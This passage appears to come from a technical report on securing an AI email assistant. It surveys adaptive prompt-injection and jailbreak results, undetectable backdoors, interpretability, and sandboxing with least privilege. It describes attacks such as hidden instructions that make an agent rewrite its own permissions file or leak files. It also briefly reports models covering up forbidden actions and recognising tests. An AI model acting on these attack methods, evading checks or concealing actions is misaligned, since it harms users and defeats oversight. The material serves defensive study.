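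Real attackers, however, do not choose emails at random. A random test estimates the average failure rate over all the emails people are likely to send, but an attacker needs only one email on which the rate is high. Such an email can exist even when the average is tiny, as Szegedy and colleagues' adversarial examples showed for images. An attacker can read the mail assistant's replies, keep the wording that came closest to working and try again. They can also practise on the same commercial model through their own account, where the company cannot see their attempts.

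*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, typically against a fixed collection of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attackers, who know the defence and tailor the attack to it.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
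|---|---|---|
| Extra text in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Learned filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; 76% for MELON, or 95% against an attacker who knew how it worked |

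The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark had success rates as low as 1 per cent against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who collectively broke every scenario in a selected set. An automated search broke 69 per cent of the same scenarios.

The defences cannot be ranked by the rates in the table, because each faced a different test. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, the filter's confidence scores. They tested whether each defence could be broken but did not measure the work factor, so a defence that failed might still deter a casual attacker. Like Anderson, they conclude that a failed attack does not prove a defence sound.

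### Prompt-injection rates by number of attempts

Some developers now report how well a model resists repeated attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) defines this measure, the resistance rate after k attempts, as the fraction of scenarios in which none of the first k adaptive attempts succeeds.

Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports it publishes with its models, contain several such results. The news site The Decoder covered two of them in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The coding figures for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 come from reports by the news site VentureBeat. Gray Swan, a security firm, ran some of the tests.

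| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding, without safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, without safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Coding, without / with safeguards | 1 | 7.03% / 2.09% |
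| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% |

The Opus 4.5 results show that testers can't calculate the success rate over many attempts from the single-attempt rate, so they have to measure how it changes with the number of attempts. If the attempts had been independent, a 4.7 per cent chance of success on each would have grown to 38 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after 100. The measured rates were 33.6 and 63 per cent, presumably because some scenarios take many more attempts than others.

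Attack success rates also depend heavily on the setting the model works in. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but attacks usually succeeded within 200 attempts when it operated a graphical interface. VentureBeat reported that results for Opus 4.8 differed by an order of magnitude across four settings. Most rows of the table therefore cannot be read as a trend. The Gray Swan general test does allow a comparison, and its success rate after 15 attempts fell by more than half between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Opus 5 as an upgrade to Opus 4.8.

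No browser attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, which is a striking improvement. But if those scenarios were a random sample, the rule of three would put the upper bound on successful attacks at about 2.3 per cent of scenarios, and that bound would cover only attackers like those in the test. The result also does not transfer to the mail assistant, which has its own prompt, tools and incoming mail, so the company has to run its own attacks on it.

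### What a test report must state

A reviewer needs enough detail to repeat the calculations. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends fixing the minimum acceptable results before testing starts and reporting each measure separately, since a combined score can hide a serious weakness. For the mail assistant, the report should state:

- The system tested: the exact model version, prompt, tools, permissions and settings, and which safeguards were on. Raising the amount of reasoning from low to very high lifted GPT-6.2 Astra from 74.3 to 92.4 per cent on Kelly and colleagues' family measure. A retrained model needs a new report, because, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, success over repeated attempts neither predicts nor bounds performance after further training.
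- The inputs: where the test mails came from, how staff chose them, and how closely they resemble the mail the assistant will receive.
- The counts: how many different mails and how many runs of each. Running one mail 3,000 times says almost nothing about the other 2,999 that staff could have tried.
- The results: success on a single run, on every run and after rewording, each with its margin of error. Failures belong in the report by type and severity, along with any forbidden actions that the assistant attempted and whether the surrounding system blocked them.
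- The marking: who or what judged the replies, and how often a human check disagreed. Nasr and colleagues warn that attackers can fool a model that acts as judge.
- The attacks: who carried them out, what they knew about the defences, whether they could see the replies, how much time and computing power they had, and the success rate after one, ten and 100 attempts.

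## Analysing the model from the inside

The tests for the mail assistant check its outputs without looking inside it, so they cover only the mails that somebody thinks of sending. Saltzer and Schroeder relied on inspection to find flaws that normal use does not reveal. Nobody can read billions of weights the way a reviewer reads the password checker's code, but researchers have looked for other ways to learn from a network's interior. Most of their methods need the weights, which the company has if it runs an open model on its own machines but usually lacks if it rents a model over the internet.

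### Dividing a trained network

A neural network has visible parts, such as layers, but these need not do separate jobs. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) ask when a trained classifier can be split into smaller components that together make the same decisions. A classifier sorts inputs into fixed classes, such as news stories into topics, by scoring each class and picking the class with the highest score.

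Earlier researchers who split up classifiers mostly checked that accuracy on a test set stayed the same. That check is too weak, because two classifiers that are each right on 95 per cent of inputs can disagree on as many as 10 per cent. If all the disagreements fall among the hardest 20 per cent of inputs to classify, the two disagree on half of those. A security reviewer cares most about these inputs, because adversarial examples work by pushing an input from one class into another.

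Lee and colleagues therefore compare the two versions near the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which an arbitrarily small change can switch the predicted class. Let f be the original classifier, g the combination of its components, and N the neighbourhood of the boundary, meaning all inputs within a distance τ of it. The first condition limits disagreement there to ε:

Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x) | x ∈ N] ≤ ε

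Two more conditions concern structure. If Sₖ is the set of neurons that component k uses and S the set in the whole network, then

|Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / |Sᵢ ∪ Sⱼ| ≤ γ for every pair of components

|Sₖ| / |S| ≤ 1 − η for every component

γ limits how much two components may overlap, and each component must leave out at least a fraction η of the network. Without these limits, a set of complete copies of the network would pass, even though checking a copy is no easier than checking the original.

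Nobody can compute the exact distance to the boundary, so Lee and colleagues use the gap between the two highest scores and treat the 20 per cent of inputs with the smallest gaps as the neighbourhood. Their program starts with one component per class and searches for counterexamples, inputs on which a smaller component is likely to go wrong. To find them, it uses an attack algorithm that alters an input until the predicted class changes. It then tests the midpoint between the original and the altered input, keeps the half whose ends still fall in different classes, and repeats until the two ends almost meet at the boundary. The program uses these inputs and ordinary data to learn which neurons each component can do without, and doesn't change the weights.

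Lee and colleagues set ε at 10 per cent, γ at 50 per cent and η at 30 per cent. They tested their own method and some standard ways of shrinking a network. The test model was BERT, a small language model, which sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories (DBPedia) or news stories into four (AG News).

| Task and method | Disagreement near the boundary | Largest overlap | Meets all conditions |
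|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia, Lee and colleagues' method | 5.2% | 36% | Yes |
| AG News, Lee and colleagues' method | 21.3% | 40% | No |
| DBPedia, Wanda, removing single weights | 1.0% | 99% | No |
| DBPedia, Wanda, removing whole neurons | 38.0% | 99% | No |
| DBPedia, removing neurons that reveal least about the class | 34.9% | 87% | No |

The third row shows why agreement with the original alone proves little. The 14 components reproduced its decisions almost perfectly because they were nearly identical networks. In the successful case, allowing for sampling error raises the disagreement to 6.4 per cent, which is still within the limit. However, individual components' disagreement with the original ranged from 1.7 per cent of boundary inputs for the best class to 51 per cent for the worst, and only the combined vote kept the total low.

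Two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, failed in every configuration, because their components either changed too many decisions or overlapped almost completely. Lee and colleagues suggest that language networks keep what they have learned about each class in a few specific neurons, while image networks spread it over many. This explanation does not easily account for the AG News result, where the same kind of language network failed on a different task. AG News has only four broad classes, so each component may have had too much to represent. However, the two tasks also differ in vocabulary and subject, and Lee and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

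Even the one success is far from what Parnas meant by a module. Every component reads the whole input, and two of them can share over a third of their neurons. A 5 per cent disagreement rate on sampled inputs also does not constrain an attacker who searches for inputs on which the components and the original differ. The practical benefit would be verifying each component separately and with less effort. Lee and colleagues claim this benefit in their introduction, but they report no measurement of it and list it as future work in their conclusion.

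The study covers classifiers, but the mail assistant writes text one token at a time. No class corresponds to "reveals another customer's contract", so there is no obvious decision boundary near which to compare two versions of the assistant. Such a comparison would first need a definition of what it means for two text generators to behave alike.

### Networks built from separate experts

Developers can also build a network in parts from the start. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. This saves computation because most of the model is idle at any moment. The experts may not be truly modular, however, because training normally adjusts them and the router together to reduce one overall error. That objective does not require an expert to hold everything about a topic, or to hold nothing else. Lee and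 colleagues note that such designs encourage specialisation but provide no test of whether the parts are meaningfully separate.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a stricter design from the Allen Institute for AI. Each data owner trains an expert on a private dataset without sharing the data. The developers then join the experts, without further joint training, through a router that uses information about each expert's subject. Whoever runs the model can include or exclude an expert at any time. The largest version has 37 billion parameters (trained numbers, mostly weights), of which 20 billion are active at once. Combining a general expert trained on public data with the independently trained experts brought an average relative improvement of 41 per cent over 31 tasks.

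This arrangement confines the influence of a dataset. If only one expert trained on the contracts, switching that expert off removes everything the model learned from them. The company could apply David C's rule about privileges by leaving the contracts expert out whenever the prompt contains a stranger's mail.

Switching off an expert in FlexOlmo may not remove a fact from the model, because the public expert may have learned the same fact from a press release. All the active experts contribute to one stream of text, so a badly trained or malicious expert can affect any answer for which the router selects it. The public expert can still follow a hidden instruction when every other expert is off. The switch also doesn't block a contract that the assistant fetches with its search tool, since that text arrives through the prompt. FlexOlmo's parts are replaceable and have a known origin, but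 their combined behaviour still needs testing after every change.

### What formal verification proves

Testing samples inputs, but formal verification proves that a network's output has some property for every input in a defined set. A tiny network shows how. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

The network accepts an input if y is greater than 0. An engineer wants to prove that it accepts every input whose two values both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. There are infinitely many such inputs, so the engineer can't test them all and instead calculates the range of possible values at each step of the network. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does h₁. The difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2. The output y is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which proves the property.

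The true minimum is 0.8. The calculation gave a lower figure because it combined the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, and no single input produces both. This gap grows with the input range. For inputs between 0.2 and 0.8, the same method gives y ≥ 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is too low to prove that the network accepts all of them, although it does. Considering two cases separately provides the proof. If x₁ is no greater than x₂, then h₂ is 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.4. Otherwise y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is also at least 0.4.

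Each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰. Practical tools combine tighter bounds with selective splitting. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on a contest between seven such tools. The problems they faced give an idea of the scale at which the field works:

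| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten rules about which turn the network advises |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence stay in the same class |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | A change of at most 1/255 per pixel value leaves the class alone |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to anything from one pixel to all of them leave the class alone |

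Researchers and companies proposed the tasks, including teams with tools in the contest, and the tools did not necessarily solve all of them. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, since it is much easier to follow the effect of one changed pixel through a large network than the effect of 150,000 changed pixels. Other tasks required proof that a larger input never gives a smaller output, or that a network steering a small aircraft keeps it stable. All these properties have exact numerical definitions.

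The sentence classifier is the example most like the mail assistant, but its proof covers less than it seems to. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof doesn't cover that model. The verifier considers the smallest box that contains the numbers for a list of software-generated rewordings. Other rewordings may fall outside the box, and an attacker will look for those.

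Verifiers contain bugs too. The contest deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and gave 10 for a right one, and one set of problems contained hidden counterexamples to catch tools that claimed false proofs. A company that relies on a verifier's proof adds the verifier to its trusted computing base.

### Bounds for one prompt at a time

Large language models have far more inputs than these methods can handle, and they choose their output at random. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, therefore fix the prompt and bound the probability of a harmful answer to it. The possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds a token. An answer's probability is the product of the token probabilities along its path, which the model supplies exactly. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful answers found by a search gives a lower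 bound on the total probability of a harmful answer. Nazeri and colleagues steer the search by pushing the model's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful text. With a poor direction, the search finds less, but the bound stays valid because it uses the unaltered model's probabilities.

A lower bound on harm can prove a model unsafe for a prompt but never safe. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute both ends of the range. Their program always expands the most probable unfinished answer, and a checker marks each finished one as acceptable or not. At any moment,

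A ≤ P(acceptable) ≤ 1 − B

where A is the total probability of the acceptable answers found so far and B that of the unacceptable ones. Suppose a test mail asks the assistant to confirm new bank details. If the refusals found so far add up to 0.90 and the confirmations to 0.02, the chance of an acceptable answer is between 0.90 and 0.98. The remaining 0.08 belongs to answers that the program has not yet explored. Unlike the estimates from random samples, these limits hold with certainty.

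Wadhwa and colleagues applied BEAVER to open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, checking for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language. With the same budget, it certified as risky up to 7.6 times as many prompts as a sampling-based verifier did. This helps people looking for faults, and the method works on models far larger than those the contest's tools handle.

The bound is certain only for one exact prompt, and only as far as the checker is right. If the checker misses an account number spelled out in words, the bound doesn't count it either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible mails of 100 tokens, so the company cannot check them one by one, and a proof covering every mail a stranger might write is not yet feasible. For a whole population of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues return to sampling. They report with 95 per cent confidence that, on every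 task and model, at least 42 per cent of the adversarial contexts in their population were risky.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

The faults discussed so far arose by accident in training, but a supplier might also plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model do what the attacker wants when an input contains a secret trigger and behave normally otherwise. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a buyer may have no feasible way to detect such a backdoor.

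Undetectable has an exact meaning here. Let f be an honestly trained model and f̃ the backdoored one. For every efficient test D, which returns 1 if it judges a model suspicious,

|Pr[D(f) = 1] − Pr[D(f̃) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

where n is a security parameter, such as the length of the attacker's key, and negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in n. An inspector who accuses backdoored models thus accuses honest ones almost equally often. The paper contains two such results, and they rest on different assumptions:

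- For an inspector who can only send inputs and see outputs, the result covers any model. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can verify. An input with a valid signature hidden in it triggers the backdoor. To find even one such input without the key, the inspector would have to forge a signature, so the result assumes that the signature scheme is secure.
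- For an inspector who has the architecture, the weights and the training data, the result covers certain algorithms that draw a set of features at random and train only the layer above them. The attacker replaces the random draw with one that contains a hidden pattern. Telling the two apart would mean solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

In the second case, the attacker can use the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. An auditor who checks the code and the dataset but not the source of randomness would miss the attack.

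Neither result proves that somebody could hide a backdoor from full inspection in a modern language model, which developers train by a different method. But they do rule out a general procedure that could clear every model of suspicion. Ordinary programs can hide backdoors too, but a reviewer can reject code that is too tangled to follow, while applying that standard to weights would mean rejecting every network.

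*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more encouraging result about a weaker attacker, one who can influence the model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. If training installs a backdoor this way, the model has learned from labelled examples to distinguish triggers from other inputs, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training will fail to install it. Kaneko tested two secret-key rules of the same form on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rose together. When the key made the rule a known hard problem, both did no better than chance.

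The defender needs examples of the trigger, though, which usually come from attack exercises or incident investigations. A reviewer who has just received a model has none. Kaneko's result also does not cover a supplier who writes the backdoor directly into the weights or manipulates the random numbers, so it gives some assurance against outsiders who slip poisoned examples into a training set but none against a dishonest developer.

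It is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without finding it, as Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed in 2025. Their idea is easiest to see when the right answers follow a linear rule f over numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock. Then for any r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

To get an answer for a suspicious input x without giving x to the model, the defender picks a random r, queries the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each query on its own is a random input, so the trigger never reaches the model. If the model errs on 1 per cent of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2 per cent of the time, whatever x contained, and repeating with a new r reduces the error further. The defender does not need the weights. But the method works only when the true answers have a known mathematical structure. Replies to customer emails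 lack one, so the defender cannot work out the right reply by combining the model's replies to random emails.

If inspecting the mail assistant's model reveals no backdoor, that is evidence against clumsy or accidental ones, but it doesn't justify giving the model a permission that the company would refuse to an untrusted program. The company can learn more by finding out who trained the model, on what data, and whether anyone else can repeat the training. If it commissions a small classifier, it can supply the random seed after the contractor has fixed the code and data, then pay someone to rerun the training and compare the weights. This comparison is meaningful only if training is reproducible, but the operations that Thinking Machines Lab made reproducible were for running models. With a large commercial model, the company has to rely on what the developer says about its training.

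### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability research tries to explain what a network does from the activity of its neurons. For years the main obstacle seemed to be that a single neuron could respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, reacted to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts in the first, and studied that second network.

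In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its evidence. An automated project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of a newer open model, Qwen3-32B, with better tools, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons have one main job (counting positive and negative activity separately), another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Jobs that look unrelated often turn out to be extensions of one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Mixture-of-experts models gave roughly similar results to ordinary ones. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges,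 Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as seldom active, predictable in their activity, and describable in a short phrase.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how one decides whether a neuron has one job or two. If it holds up, Szegedy and colleagues were too pessimistic about single units, but a reviewer would still be far from a security argument. In a network of a million neurons, 2 per cent is 20,000 unexplained neurons, and knowing what each neuron responds to would not show how they behave together on a hostile input.

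Two large laboratories have stopped making a complete explanation of a model their main goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the need for partial answers has grown. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but newer models do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Models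 have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

Translating internal activity into words has made faster progress. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first turns a snapshot of the original model's activity, a long list of numbers, into an English description. The second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The closer the match, the more information the description must have carried. Training does not reward descriptions for being true, so a fluent one may still mislead. The researchers checked their main findings by other methods.

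Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test although its output never mentioned this. This matters for every test in the previous stage of the company's review, because if a model behaves better when it detects a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves otherwise. Sending more test mails will not correct the error if the model recognises them all, but examining its internal activity may at least expose it.

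Lindsey writes that as written reasoning becomes less valuable, it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity directly. A fluent description of internal activity may be wrong, so the mail company could use such descriptions most safely after an incident. If the assistant has sent a contract to a stranger, a description of its activity at the hidden line may help show whether it treated that line as an employee's request. Investigators can check the description by removing the line and replaying the mail.

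## Isolating the model and limiting its permissions

The company cannot learn from testing or inspection what its assistant will do with every email a stranger might write. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (May 2026) argues that security should not depend on this knowledge. It recommends that engineers assume the untrusted model may request any action, and enforce the rules outside the model, at the action boundary.

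This assumption covers prompt injection, honest mistakes, backdoors and badly chosen training objectives. Any of these could lead a model to request the same forbidden action, and the system should refuse it whatever the cause. A request that the system blocks in time does not count as a security violation. A well-behaved model still helps because it makes fewer bad requests, but the security argument should also hold for one that behaves worse. If it does, the company can change models without redoing that part of the argument.

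### Building the boundary

Engineers begin by listing the interfaces that make up the action boundary. These include tools, network connections and anything the system saves and later reloads, such as notes from an earlier conversation. Interfaces that open early are easy to miss. Anthropic's 2026 engineering account *How we contain Claude across products* describes three flaws of this kind in the programming agent Claude Code. In the simplest, the program acted on a folder's settings before asking the user whether to trust the folder.

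The trusted computing base contains the operating system, the isolation software, the policy and the reference monitor. It excludes the model, most tools and anything the tools return, but includes any part of a tool that enforces a rule. Everything in the trusted computing base has to withstand the model as well as outsiders, because a manipulated model can send it any request. Newly written parts deserve the most suspicion. In Anthropic's products, the widely used isolation software held up, but a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) that the company had written itself failed.

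The model's permissions follow the rule of least privilege, and nothing it reads from outside may add to them. A permission can be much broader than it looks. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office assistant, has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its proxy allowed that address. An outside report showed that a hidden instruction could make the assistant upload a user's files to an attacker's account on the same servers. Anthropic now treats an approved address as permission to use every function available there, and the proxy checks whose credentials a request carries.

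The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry body, makes a related distinction between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there. In its example, the designers of a gym's agent restricted which service the agent could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. The mail company made the same mistake when it labelled a contract "releasable" without saying to whom.

Requests then go to the reference monitor, which can consist of several checkpoints, such as a gateway in front of the tools and a filter on outgoing traffic, as long as together they cover every route. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends fixed rules for the monitor, because a second model in that role would also be open to manipulation.

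Asking a person to approve each action is a weak substitute for isolation. Claude Code's users approved about 93 per cent of such requests, perhaps because most were harmless, but Anthropic also reports that people paid less attention the more requests they saw. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent could freely change files in its own workspace but had no network access by default, and the number of approval requests fell by 84 per cent.

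Finally, the system should record each request, the decision and the rule behind it, a practice Saltzer and Schroeder called compromise recording. Investigators also need to know what the model had read. Anthropic warns that once a hidden instruction has led an agent to leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Isolation can make monitoring harder. Claude Cowork's first version ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which the security software on customers' computers could not inspect. Administrators had to retrieve event logs afterwards instead of watching activity live.

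### Permissions that depend on the task

Christodorescu and colleagues show how quickly the right permissions for an agent change. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to post a comment saying that the work is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers store code and discuss faults. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. It should have no access to anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser session.

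The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, so the agent no longer needs permission to write. The system could erase the agent's context and work out new permissions from the new request. This is safe, but the agent loses what it learned from the first task. If the system keeps the context, it has to change the agent's permissions while the context contains text that a stranger may have written. A good summary may also require reading a second issue on which issue 745 depends. This becomes clear only after the agent has read issue 745, so the reason for giving it wider access comes from untrusted text.

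Christodorescu and colleagues hope future research will produce policy languages that let a program calculate how each new rule changes an agent's total permissions.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured what task-specific permissions gain and cost. The data were 600 office tasks at a fictional company with six departments, each labelled with the permissions it needed out of a possible 15. A small language model learned from 500 of them to predict the permissions from the task description, and Noyan tested it on the other 100. Each permission has a weight from 1 to 3 according to its risk, and all 15 add up to 31. The measure of success is

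exposure removed = weight of the permissions withheld / weight of all permissions

For example, withholding one permission of weight 3 and two of weight 2 removes 7/31, or 23 per cent. Limits based only on the employee's department removed 27.9 per cent of the exposure. Adding the task classifier raised this to 84.4 per cent.

However, the small model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 per cent of tasks. Withholding a necessary permission also counts as exposure removed, so the 84.4 per cent figure partly reflects this error. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, made the error in only 11 per cent of tasks but granted an unnecessary permission in 42 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the small model. Neither model met the standard Noyan had set beforehand, which was to withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10 per cent of tasks while at least 90 per cent of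 the permissions granted were necessary, on average across the 15 types.

When a fixed list of approved addresses replaced the classifier's decisions about sending mail outside the company, the share of tasks lacking a permission they needed fell from 21 to 18 per cent, and accuracy improved.

The classifier reads the task description, so anyone who can write part of that description can obtain extra permissions. An alternative is to check each action against the task, but this also produces errors. *SkillScope* (2026), which does this for an agent's add-on skills, identified excessive actions with about 93 per cent precision and recall, so it missed roughly 7 per cent of them.

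### Rules about actions, controls on clicks

A system may have no good place to enforce a policy, even when everyone agrees on it. An agent that uses a browser acts by clicking, typing and scrolling. A rule such as "comment on issues but never delete a project" cannot be defined in terms of clicks, because the same point on the screen may be a harmless link on one page and a delete button on another.

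In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried blocking the agent's command for opening a particular site, but the agent ran a web search for the site and clicked on the result.

ceLLMate is a browser extension that applies the rules to web requests, the messages that a browser sends to a site's server. However an agent finds its way to the right button, adding an access key to a GitLab account always sends the same kind of request to the same address, and a program can recognise it. Enforcement then works in four steps:

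1. The website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which translates requests into named actions such as "place order".
2. They or another trusted party write rules for those actions, for instance allowing an order up to a maximum price.
3. A language model selects the rules that a task needs. It sees the user's request and the descriptions of the rules but no web pages, so a hidden instruction on a page cannot affect its choice. The user confirms the selection.
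4. The extension checks each request against the selected rules while the agent works.

The rules themselves need care. A limit of $50 per order still allows two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can also count requests.

Three models from late 2025 or earlier selected exactly the right rules for at least 94 per cent of tasks on each of three kinds of website. They did less well on shopping tasks that also required them to fill in a value such as a price limit, getting everything right in 81 to 97 per cent of cases. To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues imitated an attacker with complete control of the model by replacing the agent with 12 scripts that directly attempted harmful actions, such as deleting a project or stealing an access token. ceLLMate blocked all 12. It made pages take 7 to 15 per cent longer to load, depending on the size of the sitemap.

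Each of these attacks needed an action that the task's rules did not allow, so the test shows the enforcement works but does not measure what share of real attacks it would stop. ceLLMate does not check the text of comments, so a comment can contain a secret if the rules allow commenting. It also gives no extra protection against actions missing from the sitemap. Meng and colleagues wrote GitLab's sitemap by hand, with 51 entries, and the scheme depends on other sites writing their own.

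The mail assistant avoids part of this problem because its tools already have meaningful names. A program can easily read the recipient's address in a request to send a reply. But a rule against disclosing confidential terms depends on what the reply means, and the sending tool receives the reply only as a string of characters.

### Eleven attacks

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies its eleven attacks by the principles they violated. Besides least privilege and complete mediation, it uses tamper resistance (an attacker cannot alter the trusted computing base), secure information flow (sensitive data cannot reach untrusted places) and the "human weak link" (the design accounts for people's mistakes).

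| Product or attack | Result | Principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Private data leaked | Least privilege, complete mediation, information flow |
| Devin, exposed ports | The agent's files became public | Least privilege, information flow |
| ChatGPT's memory feature | Later conversations leaked | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| Amp | Attacker's commands ran on the user's computer | Tamper resistance, information flow |
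| DeepSeek | Attacker took over an account | Complete mediation, information flow |
| Command-line tools | Attacker gained control of the terminal | Complete mediation, information flow |
| ChatGPT Operator | Personal details leaked | Information flow, human weak link |
| Devin, secrets | Access keys leaked | Least privilege, information flow |
| Cursor | Access keys leaked | Least privilege, information flow |
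| Claude Code | Access keys leaked | Least privilege, information flow |
| AI ClickFix | Agent ran an attacker's commands | Least privilege, information flow, human weak link |

Amp is a programming agent whose settings file listed the commands it could run without approval. The agent could edit that file, so a hidden instruction could make it extend its own permissions. Devin, another programming agent, had a tool that made programs reachable from the internet for testing. The tool could expose anything on the agent's machine, including the whole file system, which was far more than testing required.

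The classification is a matter of judgement. The paper's case descriptions also attribute the ChatGPT memory leak to a lack of least privilege, and the Cursor attack to poor tamper resistance and incomplete mediation, but the table omits these causes. The sample is also narrow, since one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, published ten of the eleven attacks. Most of them are data leaks, so information flow appears in every row, as expected. Nobody rebuilt these products according to the principles and attacked them again, so the claim that the principles would have prevented the attacks rests on argument. The argument is convincing for Amp, because letting a program rewrite its own permissions would be a fault in any system.

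### AgentSandbox

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, tested a design based on security principles. Their AgentSandbox keeps the user's personal data with one long-lived agent and creates a temporary agent for each task. If the user asks for a trip to Paris, a component called the data minimiser gives the temporary agent only the details it needs for the booking. The temporary agent deals with airlines and hotels through a firewall, which checks every message against a fixed format and a set of rules. A filter then examines the agent's results before the long-lived agent sees them. If a dishonest hotel service plants an instruction to reveal the user's social security number, the temporary agent cannot reveal it because it does not have it. The system deletes the temporary agent when the task ends, so the instruction cannot affect later tasks.

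They tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four areas:

| Area | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, AgentSandbox | Tasks completed without attack, undefended | Tasks completed without attack, AgentSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 49.3% | 5.6% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
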